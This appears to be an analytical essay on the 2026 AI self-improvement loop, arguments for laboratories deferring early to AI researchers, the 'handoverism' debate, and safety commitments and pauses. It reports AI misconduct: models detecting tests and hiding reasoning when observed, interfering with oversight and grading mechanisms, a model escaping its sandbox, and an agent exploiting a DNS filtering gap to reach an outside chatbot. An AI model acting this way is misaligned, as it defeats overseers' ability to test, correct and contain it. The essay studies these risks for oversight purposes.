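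### How strong the loop was in late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. In their data, doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They take r to be 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point.

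Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much effort each point adds by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with the much newer Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The benefit was close to nothing in early 2025, but by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

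That conclusion is sensitive to two of the numbers. The value of 1 for r is lower than the estimates Chan and colleagues use, and the fourfold gain comes from a survey. The table shows the product of the three parts of the estimate for different values of each. A product above 1 means the loop sustains itself.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
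| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| 12 times | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.92 |

With the highest estimate of r, the fourfold gain is already enough. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model gave METR the twelvefold figure in the autumn. That model is probably more than 16 points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the results in the bottom row. At 20 points, for instance, the first of those results falls to 0.81.

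All the survey figures are probably too high, and they overstate the speed-up of research that has to wait for experiments. The loop was probably still below the threshold, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Two of the economists, who work at METR, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note (METR, 2026). They were least certain about how much a better model speeds up the discovery of better methods, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

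Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are likely approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. It does show that senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to sign a paper that put the loop below the threshold in September 2026.

In the same month, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. People use the term for anything from the slightest feedback to fully autonomous growth, according to METR's note. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. By that definition Anthropic had not reached it, since in its September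 index the company found no research that Claude had done with full autonomy.

METR's November figures support Amodei on the direction of change, but they don't show whether the loop sustains itself. Passing the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is twice the baseline pace, wouldn't show that either, because a laboratory can work twice as fast and stay at that speed, or slow down again as ideas run out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics, to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because a laboratory has bought more chips. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone notices a speed-up.

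Other recent figures mostly measure laboratories' use of AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 working days of AI agent time for each human working day in November. This suggests that staff find the agents useful, but the growth equation depends on how many discoveries result.

There is also some evidence that AI judgment about research is improving. When Anthropic compared Claude's research choices with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. If the improvement continues, choosing what to study may hold the loop back less than it does now.

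Laboratories could reduce the uncertainty without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how laboratories divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on what laboratories spend on running AI researchers. They also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expected doubling the staff to help very little, a laboratory would struggle to argue that more AI researchers would speed it up tenfold.

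### Why belief in the loop can cause early deferral

A laboratory can act on the possibility of a strong research loop without proof of one. Suppose its leaders think there is a 10% chance that AI researchers will speed up their work tenfold and a 90% chance that they will speed it up by 1.5 times. A three-month lead is then worth an average of 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 4.5, or about seven months of progress at the old pace. More than two-fifths of that comes from the unlikely tenfold case. A leader who doesn't expect a tenfold speedup could therefore still feel that six weeks of verification would take too long.

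Leaders may consider a self-accelerating research loop more likely than that. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), some of them declared in August that machines were beginning to accelerate their own development. Pistillo and colleagues quote the companies as expecting that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself", and report that the companies expect AI to develop its successors without humans between 2027 and 2028.

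A laboratory that doubts the loop may still expect a rival who believes in it to defer to its AI researchers early, and in the race models that expectation alone can be enough to make the doubting laboratory defer early too. Disappointing results may not weaken belief in the loop, since it could be above the threshold before any speed-up is visible. A laboratory could therefore go on thinking indefinitely that the explosion was about to start.

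Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. A session that never waited would finish in as little as a fifth of the time. Deferring to the AI might speed up the whole project much less, because an engineer can run several sessions at once and a waiting session needn't delay the project much. The figure also doesn't separate time spent waiting for checks from time spent waiting for simple instructions.

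### Why the same belief favours slowing down

If research goes ten times as fast, a laboratory makes thirty months of progress at the old pace while its safety team spends three months studying a new model. A flaw in the model that starts the loop could spread to every successor built in that time. At 1.5 times the old pace, the laboratory makes 4.5 months of progress and can more easily go back and retrain. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an acceleration would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Chan and colleagues give the same warning and add that governments would have to prepare before the acceleration began. Anthropic accepts that monitoring AI systems and shaping their behaviour well would become much more important if those systems could build their own successors.

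Amodei cites his belief that the loop has started as a reason to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if laboratories spent the time on alignment. He didn't support a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers would have learned little from studying them. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong.

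A weak loop gives a laboratory little reason to defer to its AI researchers early, since it would lose only about two months of progress by spending six weeks on verification. When the loop is strong, the laboratory loses more progress by verifying, but undetected flaws are also more dangerous, so a strong loop favours deferral mainly for a laboratory that expects its rival not to wait. A laboratory that cites the loop as its reason for dropping checks should therefore be able to say what it has done to find out whether its rival would wait.

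Slowing down also has drawbacks. Amodei himself expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so any delay would harm some patients. If the loop is weak and most progress comes from buying more chips, limits on AI research would delay those benefits without removing much danger. The extra time would also do little good unless laboratories used it to study their models. A laboratory that waited alone would give up its lead without giving anyone else more time, which is why the second and third steps of Amodei's plan depend on other companies and governments.

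## Testing the argument that deferring early is the safer choice

While a careful laboratory verifies its AI researchers, a careless rival can catch up and build something dangerous. Some safety researchers therefore think that a careful laboratory with little time might make everyone safer by deferring to its AI researchers before it has finished verifying them. A laboratory that mainly fears losing customers could give the same reason, which would sound better than the real one. To tell the two apart, an assessor needs to know what must be true for the argument to hold.

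### Greenblatt's case for handing over to a weaker model

Greenblatt sets out the most developed version of this argument in his post for Redwood Research. He starts from the outside dangers a laboratory faces, such as a rival's misaligned AI, a hostile government or terrorists who use AI. Handling them takes a great deal of research and strategy, which the laboratory has to finish before the dangers arrive. If its staff can't work fast enough, its AIs will have to do much of this work, including some that nobody has time to check.

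Greenblatt prefers AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, mainly because of the danger of scheming, but a weaker model would also do less damage if somebody stole it. The laboratory might even recover after trusting a schemer, although he doesn't think this hope is promising.

A stronger model would work faster, but he thinks this gains little, because people need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover no matter how fast the AI is. Suppose they need 90 days, and the AI then has to do a year's worth of human thinking. An AI that works 20 times as fast as a person needs another 18 days, and one that works 500 times as fast needs less than one. The whole job takes 91 days with the stronger model instead of 108, and to save those 17 days the laboratory would have to trust a more dangerous system.

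The first AIs don't have to be perfect, because part of their job is to make themselves and their successors more trustworthy. Greenblatt calls the effort this takes a tax on progress. He thinks it could be close to nothing or ten times the effort that goes into capabilities, and he measures the total in months of lead. If the lead is too short for this work, the AIs could try to gain time by sharing alignment methods with rivals, arguing for new policies or sabotaging foreign adversaries. A laboratory that had fully deferred to its AIs would have no reliable way to tell whether sabotage served safety.

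Greenblatt tentatively estimates that, after a good start, the AIs have a better than 90% chance of managing the dangers with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. The overall chance of success also depends on how likely a good start is. If a laboratory has a 60% chance of starting well, and a bad start nearly always ends in disaster, its overall chance is about 54%. The one-month lead is in addition to the months people need to prepare.

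Greenblatt warns that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be "highly preferable". He thinks full deferral is probably the best strategy for a laboratory in a great hurry that can't get more time, but he says he won't argue for that claim in the post, which is mostly about how to defer well. A laboratory could use his post to plan a rushed handover, but would need its own reasons for rushing.

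Those reasons have to come from comparing the AI's capability and trustworthiness with those of the people it would replace. A shortage of time changes this comparison, because people who can't finish before a rival arrives are less useful, however trustworthy they are. A laboratory could then reasonably accept an AI that it would reject if it had another year. But the AI is no more trustworthy than before, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the point at which deferring looks no worse than the alternatives "might eventually be extremely risky".

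### How much thinking has to fit into the lead

A 2026 forum post that condenses Greenblatt's reasoning describes a scenario in which a reasonable company's rival is three months from a software-driven intelligence explosion. To respond safely, the company might need breakthroughs in machine learning and philosophy that would normally take people 25 to 125 years. That is 100 to 500 times as much work as people could do in a three-month lead at the normal pace.

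AIs that reason about as well as human experts could in principle do 25 years of work in three months. They might think 50 times as fast as people, and running 100,000 copies instead of employing 1,000 researchers might add another factor of 10 or 20. But if people have to read the results, learn the new methods and develop a feel for them, checking is roughly as hard as doing the work. By the post's guess, good oversight tools would allow a tenfold gain but not a hundredfold one. A tenfold gain would yield only two and a half years of work in three months. On these figures, the company must either leave the outside danger unsolved or stop making its AIs wait for people to check their work.

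The post also describes a trap for a company that waits too long. Its current AIs can no longer finish the work in the time left, so it trains a stronger model. Training uses up more of the lead, so the company then needs an even stronger model.

The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of 25 to 125 years, which is a guess. With a tenfold gain, a company with a six-month lead could keep its checks if the work would take people five years or less, and a one-year lead would cover ten years of work. Nobody has measured how many years of thinking it would take to handle a reckless rival, and some responses need little new theory, such as warning a government or showing the rival evidence that its model is dangerous. A laboratory that claims to have no time for checks should be able to list the problems its AIs must solve and estimate how long people would need for each.

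The post lists ways its argument could fail. The company might race as fast as it can and never use its AIs for safety. It might keep training until a fixed date, whatever its models can already do. Larger models might scheme less, for instance if they learn from fewer examples that people have graded more carefully. Improving an AI's strategic reasoning would also help anyone who wanted to use it to seize power, and checks on the AI wouldn't stop a chief executive or government that could change them.

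The simple argument also leaves out timing. An early disaster is worse than a later one, because a laboratory that hands control to a scheming AI after one month loses five months in which the rival might have stumbled, a government might have stepped in or the laboratories might have reached an agreement. The risk of theft, however, favors deferring early, since a stolen model can wipe out a lead overnight and holding a powerful model for months gives thieves longer to try.

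The post ends with doubts about its own method. Its conclusion depends on many uncertain steps all being correct, and simple rules, such as not doing things that seem likely to cause a catastrophe, might be a better guide.

### A worked trade-off

Suppose a laboratory has an AI that could take over its research. If it defers at once, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe because the AI is untrustworthy. Verification lowers this risk, but the most useful checks come first, so the risk after t months is 0.30 × e^(−t/3), which halves about every two months. Each month of waiting also adds two percentage points of risk from rivals and thieves. The total risk is

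0.30 × e^(−t/3) + 0.02t

Verification is worth continuing as long as another month of it removes more risk than it adds. The two amounts are equal when 0.10 × e^(−t/3) = 0.02, which gives t = 3 ln 5, or about 4.8 months.

| Months of verification | Risk from the laboratory's own AI | Risk from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 21.5% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| 2.1 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 19.2% |
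| 4.8 | 6.0% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 16.0% | 18.1% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 24.0% | 24.5% |

Supporters of early deferral are right that a laboratory can wait too long, since verifying for a year would be riskier than verifying for a month. But the best date to defer is still nearly five months away.

Now suppose the laboratory is frightened of its rivals and thinks each month of waiting adds five points of risk instead of two. It will stop waiting after 2.1 months, believing that this is the safest date, and its true risk of catastrophe will be 19.2%. That is 3.5 points higher than if it had estimated the risk of waiting correctly, even though no one decided to be reckless.

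A laboratory that underestimated the danger from its own AI by the same factor, putting it at 12% instead of 30%, would also stop after 2.1 months. The best date depends only on the ratio between the two dangers, so an assessor can't tell from the date which estimate was wrong.

Erring towards caution adds less risk here. If the laboratory thought waiting added only 0.8 points a month, again an error by a factor of 2.5, it would verify for 7.6 months and face a true risk of 17.6%. This asymmetry depends on the numbers and the shape of the curve. A laboratory that faced a sudden deadline could lose everything by arriving a week late. But without such a deadline, a laboratory unsure of its rivals has some reason to lean towards more checking.

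Reducing the outside danger lowers total risk more than choosing the best date to defer. If that danger added only one percentage point of risk each month, the best choice would be 6.9 months of verification, with a total risk of 9.9%, which is 5.8 points lower than before. This fits Greenblatt's preference for gaining time, and treaties are one way to gain it.

The example is more troubling if the rival uses the same formula. Suppose laboratory B hears that laboratory A has deferred early and concludes that A is now more dangerous, so that each month of waiting really does add five points of risk. B's best time to defer is then 2.1 months, with a total risk of 25.4%, and once B defers, A has more to fear from B. Two laboratories that both planned nearly five months of verification could therefore push each other into deferring early. Greenblatt's case for a reasonable company deferring early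 assumes a reckless rival, but two reasonable companies could make each other reckless in this way.

Tests that miss part of the danger also shorten the best period of verification. Suppose half of the original 30% risk comes from scheming that the tests can't detect. The laboratory's best choice is then to stop testing after about 2.7 months, with a total risk of 26.5%. Further testing would remove little more risk, so the formula gives an earlier deferral date even though the AI is much more dangerous. But the formula compares only deferral dates. The laboratory could also keep human checks and accept slower research, or spend the time developing tests that detect scheming. It should defer only if those choices would leave a total risk above 26.5%.

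### Whether the conditions hold in late 2026

The argument needs an AI that is good enough to defer to, and current evidence suggests that none is. Greenblatt suggests that a reasonable target is to match the judgment of top human experts in safety research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could invent a training method as useful as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human method's performance gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The study tested only one invention, and its models are already a few months old, so newer ones may do better.

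OpenAI also reports large gaps in its agents' abilities. By October 2026 they could complete on their own an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These success rates are well below those of top human experts, but rates that double or nearly triple in seven months could reach the necessary level while a laboratory is still arguing about what to do.

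Expert forecasters can also be wrong about how fast this happens. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Faster progress makes a rushed handover more likely and leaves less time to find out what a good start would require.

The company also has to be reasonable, meaning that it would slow down if it found serious problems. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents a statement, signed by a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders, that accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. This doesn't show that Anthropic is unreasonable, because a company that wanted to reach the technology before a worse rival would behave in the same way. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a company's stated aims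 whether it is reasonable.

Both large laboratories have mixed records. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for weeks to improve its security. But Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. She also reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, and that it released the model anyway. Rodriguez is arguing for a slowdown, and a release with extra safeguards might still have been a sensible decision. A rule that lets a laboratory lower its standards in response to rivals' behaviour is harder to defend as caution, although it might sometimes stop a reckless rival from taking the whole market.

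The lead also has to be real, and long enough to cover both the preparation and the month or so that the AIs need afterwards. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest Astra model matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and trails it by three points on another index. If the companies' internal models were as closely matched as these scores suggest, neither company would have a month's lead. But internal models are sometimes a couple of months ahead of public ones, according to Michael Sellitto of Anthropic in Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), so the scores may not reflect them. Both companies could therefore believe they were ahead and plan to use a lead that only one of them, or neither, had.

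Greenblatt's argument also depends on tests that aren't misleading, and current models give reason to doubt that the tests meet this condition. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it somebody was reading. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 safety tests, the model recognises 500 of them, and it behaves well in all 1,000. If the laboratory knows which 500 the model didn't recognise, it can still say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.6% of similar situations. If it doesn't know, it can't tell how much of the good behaviour was a response to being tested. A scheming model might also behave well in every test it didn't recognise, because none of them offered anything worth the risk.

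Anthropic has given investors similar warnings about its own systems. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports a passage in the October filing about incidents in which AI models, including Anthropic's, tried to interfere with the mechanisms that grade or oversee them. AI systems that assessed other models had also misbehaved. Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover every internal use and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Lawyers had reason to state these dangers strongly, but the incidents are better evidence than general warnings, and they are direct evidence against using AI reviewers to certify an AI for deferral.

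The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also thinks time is short but reaches a different conclusion. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50% if laboratories press ahead as fast as they can. He would pause progress on AI methods until security and alignment are ready. He also fears that if a laboratory built a very powerful model and then held it back, there would be a good chance of the model being stolen. This makes waiting after training more dangerous, which supports part of Greenblatt's case. But it supports stopping before training even more, because laboratories have to choose between handing over now and holding a dangerous model for longer only if somebody has built the model.

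### Evidence that would separate caution from fear

A laboratory that followed Greenblatt's argument would stop making its models more capable once one was good enough to take over safety research, which a laboratory driven mainly by competition would be unlikely to do. Greenblatt worries that companies will keep scaling up "with safety as a possible excuse", and that they will put off preparing for a handover because it sounds more frightening than building a stronger model. An assessor could therefore compare the date when a laboratory judged a model good enough with the dates of its next large training runs.

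The argument for deferring early applies to safety research and strategy that people can't finish in time. It gives no reason to stop reviewing code that improves a commercial product, or changes that make the next model more capable when the current one is already capable enough. A laboratory that had dropped far more checks on capabilities work than on safety work would need another justification.

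A laboratory that argues deferring early is safer should also spend in line with that argument. OpenAI reports that the documented working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth picked up after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. This is some evidence that OpenAI responds to danger, but a laboratory preparing to defer would also need to show that the extra time went to hard-to-check problems and tests for scheming.

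The laboratory should write down its estimates before it decides. In the worked example, these are the current danger from its AI, how quickly verification lowers that danger and how much danger each month of waiting adds. It should also name a test result that would make it keep its checks. If its estimate of the danger from rivals rises whenever a product is late, or if it moves its own threshold for worry after passing it, pressure is the more likely explanation. If the estimate falls when a rival offers good evidence of careful checks, and the laboratory then verifies for longer, it is probably weighing the risks honestly.

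An honest laboratory could still be wrong, so somebody outside has to examine the evidence directly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming, points out that outsiders used to examine mainly the final version of a model shortly before release. Some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the laboratory is using a model internally, which is also when early deferral happens. For example, the model might try to corrupt its successor. An evaluator with full access could see how often the model recognised tests, which checks staff had dropped and what the laboratory knew about its rivals at the time.

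A last piece of evidence is whether the laboratory tried to get more time. Greenblatt would much rather have more time than rush, so a laboratory that relies on his argument should have asked rivals or governments for a slowdown and offered something in return. Failed attempts would support its claim that it had no alternative. But asking is easy, and a laboratory that asked while expecting a refusal would leave much the same public record.

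### The dispute over "handoverism"

By late 2026, debate over whether AI should eventually take charge had spread well beyond safety researchers. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good, and he urged his audience to reject that consensus.

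Ball's essay version of the argument, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, gives his own views, not necessarily the company's. He imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and manages money better than people can, even people who use AI themselves. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. When every company does this, people lose control of the economy without anyone having chosen that result. Ball's argument extends the pressure on laboratories to drop their checks to all businesses, and it explains why a company might hand over control without believing that the AI is trustworthy.

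Critics call the belief that AIs should or must take charge "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a similar view from an unnamed employee of a large laboratory. He told her he expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity, which he didn't prefer but thought much better than everyone dying. One employee's view doesn't establish how common the belief is, though Teslo says it is not unusual in San Francisco. The employee's reasoning has the same form as the case for early deferral, since he compares a handover only with something worse and treats stopping as impossible.

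On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Anthropic and its competitors had clashed over such ideas. Her sources said that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should eventually give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), she also cited an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anonymous sources and a slide from several years ago are weak evidence of what the company plans now, and its rivals stand to gain from the accusation.

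Amodei replied the same day that turning over governance to AI was "a terrible idea". In the full reply, published in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares rule by AI to autocracy and argues that giving up self-determination wouldn't be justified even if AI made better decisions. Mowshowitz checked the denial and found it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

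He separates governing people from doing tasks, such as driving a car, designing a drug or writing software. His view of automating tasks is mixed, because it can save lives but also has drawbacks. The distinction is sensible, but AI research doesn't fit neatly on either side. Writing training code is a task, while deciding what a successor should value, or whether it is safe to build, affects how much control people will have later. A laboratory could oppose government by AI and still defer to AI on research decisions that make it more likely.

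Amodei seems to recognise this. In his reply, which Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that AI used too autonomously to build its successors might improve faster than people could control or adjust to, so "we may want limits on this process". He also urges caution about using AI for alignment research, because people may not be able to trust its work. He repeats Anthropic's position from early November that Claude probably could not safely build one frontier model after another "without meaningful human supervision or understanding". On 3 December Sellitto called that prospect "extremely dangerous" and said it could arrive as early as 2027 if nobody intervened.

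Other researchers have rejected a handover, according to Mowshowitz's survey of the debate. The alignment researcher Jan Leike disavowed the consensus Ball describes. Apollo Research warned about the risks of a handoff and asked that the government receive reports on how much of the research loop companies had automated. Such reports would not prevent early deferral, but they would let officials know it was happening.

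Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, offered more of an alternative. He wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI, and wants aligned systems to stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to prevent those from endangering the world. He thinks the industry is not on course for this and would need a cap on the rate of progress, which he does not know how to set or enforce. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have moved in a similar direction, calling in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

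In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Barak's post and thinks it shows that nobody has a plan. He argues that strong forces will push towards a handover once somebody builds a superintelligence, and that the known alternatives all look worse in some way. Saying that a handover is not the plan therefore doesn't amount to a plan. His own answer is to avoid building superintelligence. That would remove the dilemma, but one laboratory can't achieve it alone, and patients whom AI might have cured would bear some of the harm.

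The objection applies to laboratories that publicly reject a handover while their staff check less of the work each month. The OpenAI researcher roon replied to the critics that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that the organisations that gave more of themselves to AI have been the most successful. This agrees with Ball's description of the incentives, but it is a poor reason to think that the next step is safe.

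Greenblatt's proposal differs from what most of these critics attack. He wants people to keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth, and wants the AIs to remain corrigible, meaning they accept correction from the people in charge. But under full deferral those people couldn't force a misaligned AI to accept correction, so their control would depend on the AI's good behaviour. The critics are right to call that a loss of control, and Greenblatt agrees. He would answer that a laboratory might have to choose between this and a worse loss of control to somebody else's AI.

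Anthropic's November position rules out only the extreme case in which Claude works fully autonomously and without meaningful supervision or understanding. A company could comply with it while its engineers approved training changes they had no time to read, depending on what the company counted as meaningful. The position is also an expectation about safety, which Anthropic could revise if its rivals' models improved or its own tests looked reassuring.

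## Designing a commitment that one laboratory can keep

If a laboratory can revise its position on deferral whenever a rival's model improves, outsiders can't rely on that position. To turn it into a commitment, the laboratory has to decide in advance what triggers the commitment, what it will then hold back and for how long, what it exempts, who can confirm that it complied, and how it may change or drop the promise.

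A laboratory could promise that for 30 days after a training run ends, the new model will not write or approve any change to the training of its successor, except to fix security holes. An outside evaluator would read the log of every job the model worked on and check compliance by comparing the date of any such change with the date the training run ended. The laboratory would have to announce any weakening of the rule 90 days before relying on it, so a manager under pressure couldn't quietly suspend it for a week. If the laboratory promised only to use new models responsibly in its research, nobody could show that it had broken the promise.

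A longer hold leaves more time for verification, but the laboratory gives up more by keeping it and will be more tempted to abandon it. A wide exemption means the laboratory gives up little, because staff can do much of the forbidden work under another name. Outside confirmation matters to rivals as well as the public, because in the race models one laboratory's commitment can persuade another to slow down only if the other believes it.

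### The pledge Anthropic removed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a test showed that a model had a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic would hold the model back until it had strong enough safeguards. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it couldn't provide them. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which become stricter as models become more dangerous.

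Anthropic had promised in that policy to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it later removed the promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but without the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised for the next level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main list of changes on its website didn't mention the removal, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

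Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections in its policy when its test results triggered them, and it knew in advance what they would require. But it dropped its promise to work out, before going further, how it would recognise the next level of danger.

The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, which removed the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explaining why the company would not bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

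Kaplan's reason has some support in the race models. In the two-laboratory example, the chance of catastrophe was 23% when one laboratory verified and the other deferred early, only slightly below the 25% when both deferred. A careful company that stops can leave the race without slowing it. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is when a laboratory is most tempted to drop its checks. It also makes the company's decision depend on its own estimate of its lead, and a company afraid of its rivals will tend to underestimate its lead. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* argues that a stop controlled by the company becomes negotiable as soon as the company's policy takes rivals into account.

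*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's defence of the change, explains that the commitments never had to be ironclad to be useful, because governments would find it easier to require a precaution that many developers had adopted or agreed was important. This is a reasonable purpose for a voluntary policy, and the approach may have worked for some safeguards. But the 2026 version no longer contains an unconditional pause for lawmakers to copy.

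Some commitments in version 3.0 still apply whatever competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections once a model reaches its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If a model could carry out high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. Once a model reaches the threshold for automated research, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims it calls "ambitious but achievable".

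Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the research threshold. An outside review helped bring about the announcement, so the trigger in this part of the policy worked. But if the February wording still applied, the announcement obliged Anthropic to work towards its own goals and let it go on using its AI researchers as before.

### Keeping Mythos from the public

In February 2026, the same month it removed the pledge, Anthropic began holding back a finished model, Mythos, because the model could find thousands of unpatched security holes in major operating systems and browsers. It gave about forty companies access in April but kept the model from general release until June. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got in on the day of the announcement by using a contractor's access to an outside company's systems.

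Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay, techtrenches.dev reports. He makes a similar claim about 2022, when Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and didn't release it. According to NDTV, he thinks the company probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, while the world gained a few months.

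These are Amodei's own estimates, and nobody can test what would have happened with an earlier release. Still, four months without general sales of its strongest model almost certainly cost Anthropic revenue. The company had not promised in advance to hold Mythos back, though. It assessed the danger of a particular model and accepted the cost. That shows it will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but not whether it would keep a promise it had come to regret.

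Holding back a release also does little to prevent early deferral, because the laboratory's own staff can go on using the model. A company could keep a model from the public for months while using it to help build its successor. The company would look cautious, and its research lead might even grow, since rivals couldn't study the model or train on its outputs. An assessor who wants to know about deferral should therefore ask when the company began using the model internally.

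### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses restricted work inside the company. According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment where staff test it. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

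The second pause followed less than a month later. According to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese-language report, an agent with an information-search task tried to reach a search engine directly on 20 September and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human team received it three minutes later.

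On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its newest models, and any use of them with outside tools. It decided not to restart the affected training run, even though the run already penalised the model for this kind of escape, and to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model within its task. OpenAI also warned that it might need to pause again. Customers could still use ChatGPT as normal.

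The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI may have had both in mind, but in either case it stopped because an AI had visibly done something wrong. A visible incident makes a pause easier to justify to staff and investors, but waiting for one leaves less obvious dangers unaddressed. Unlike an agent breaking through a filter, a persuasive but mistaken safety analysis sets off no alarm, so a laboratory that pauses only after incidents could go on deferring to bad research for a long time.

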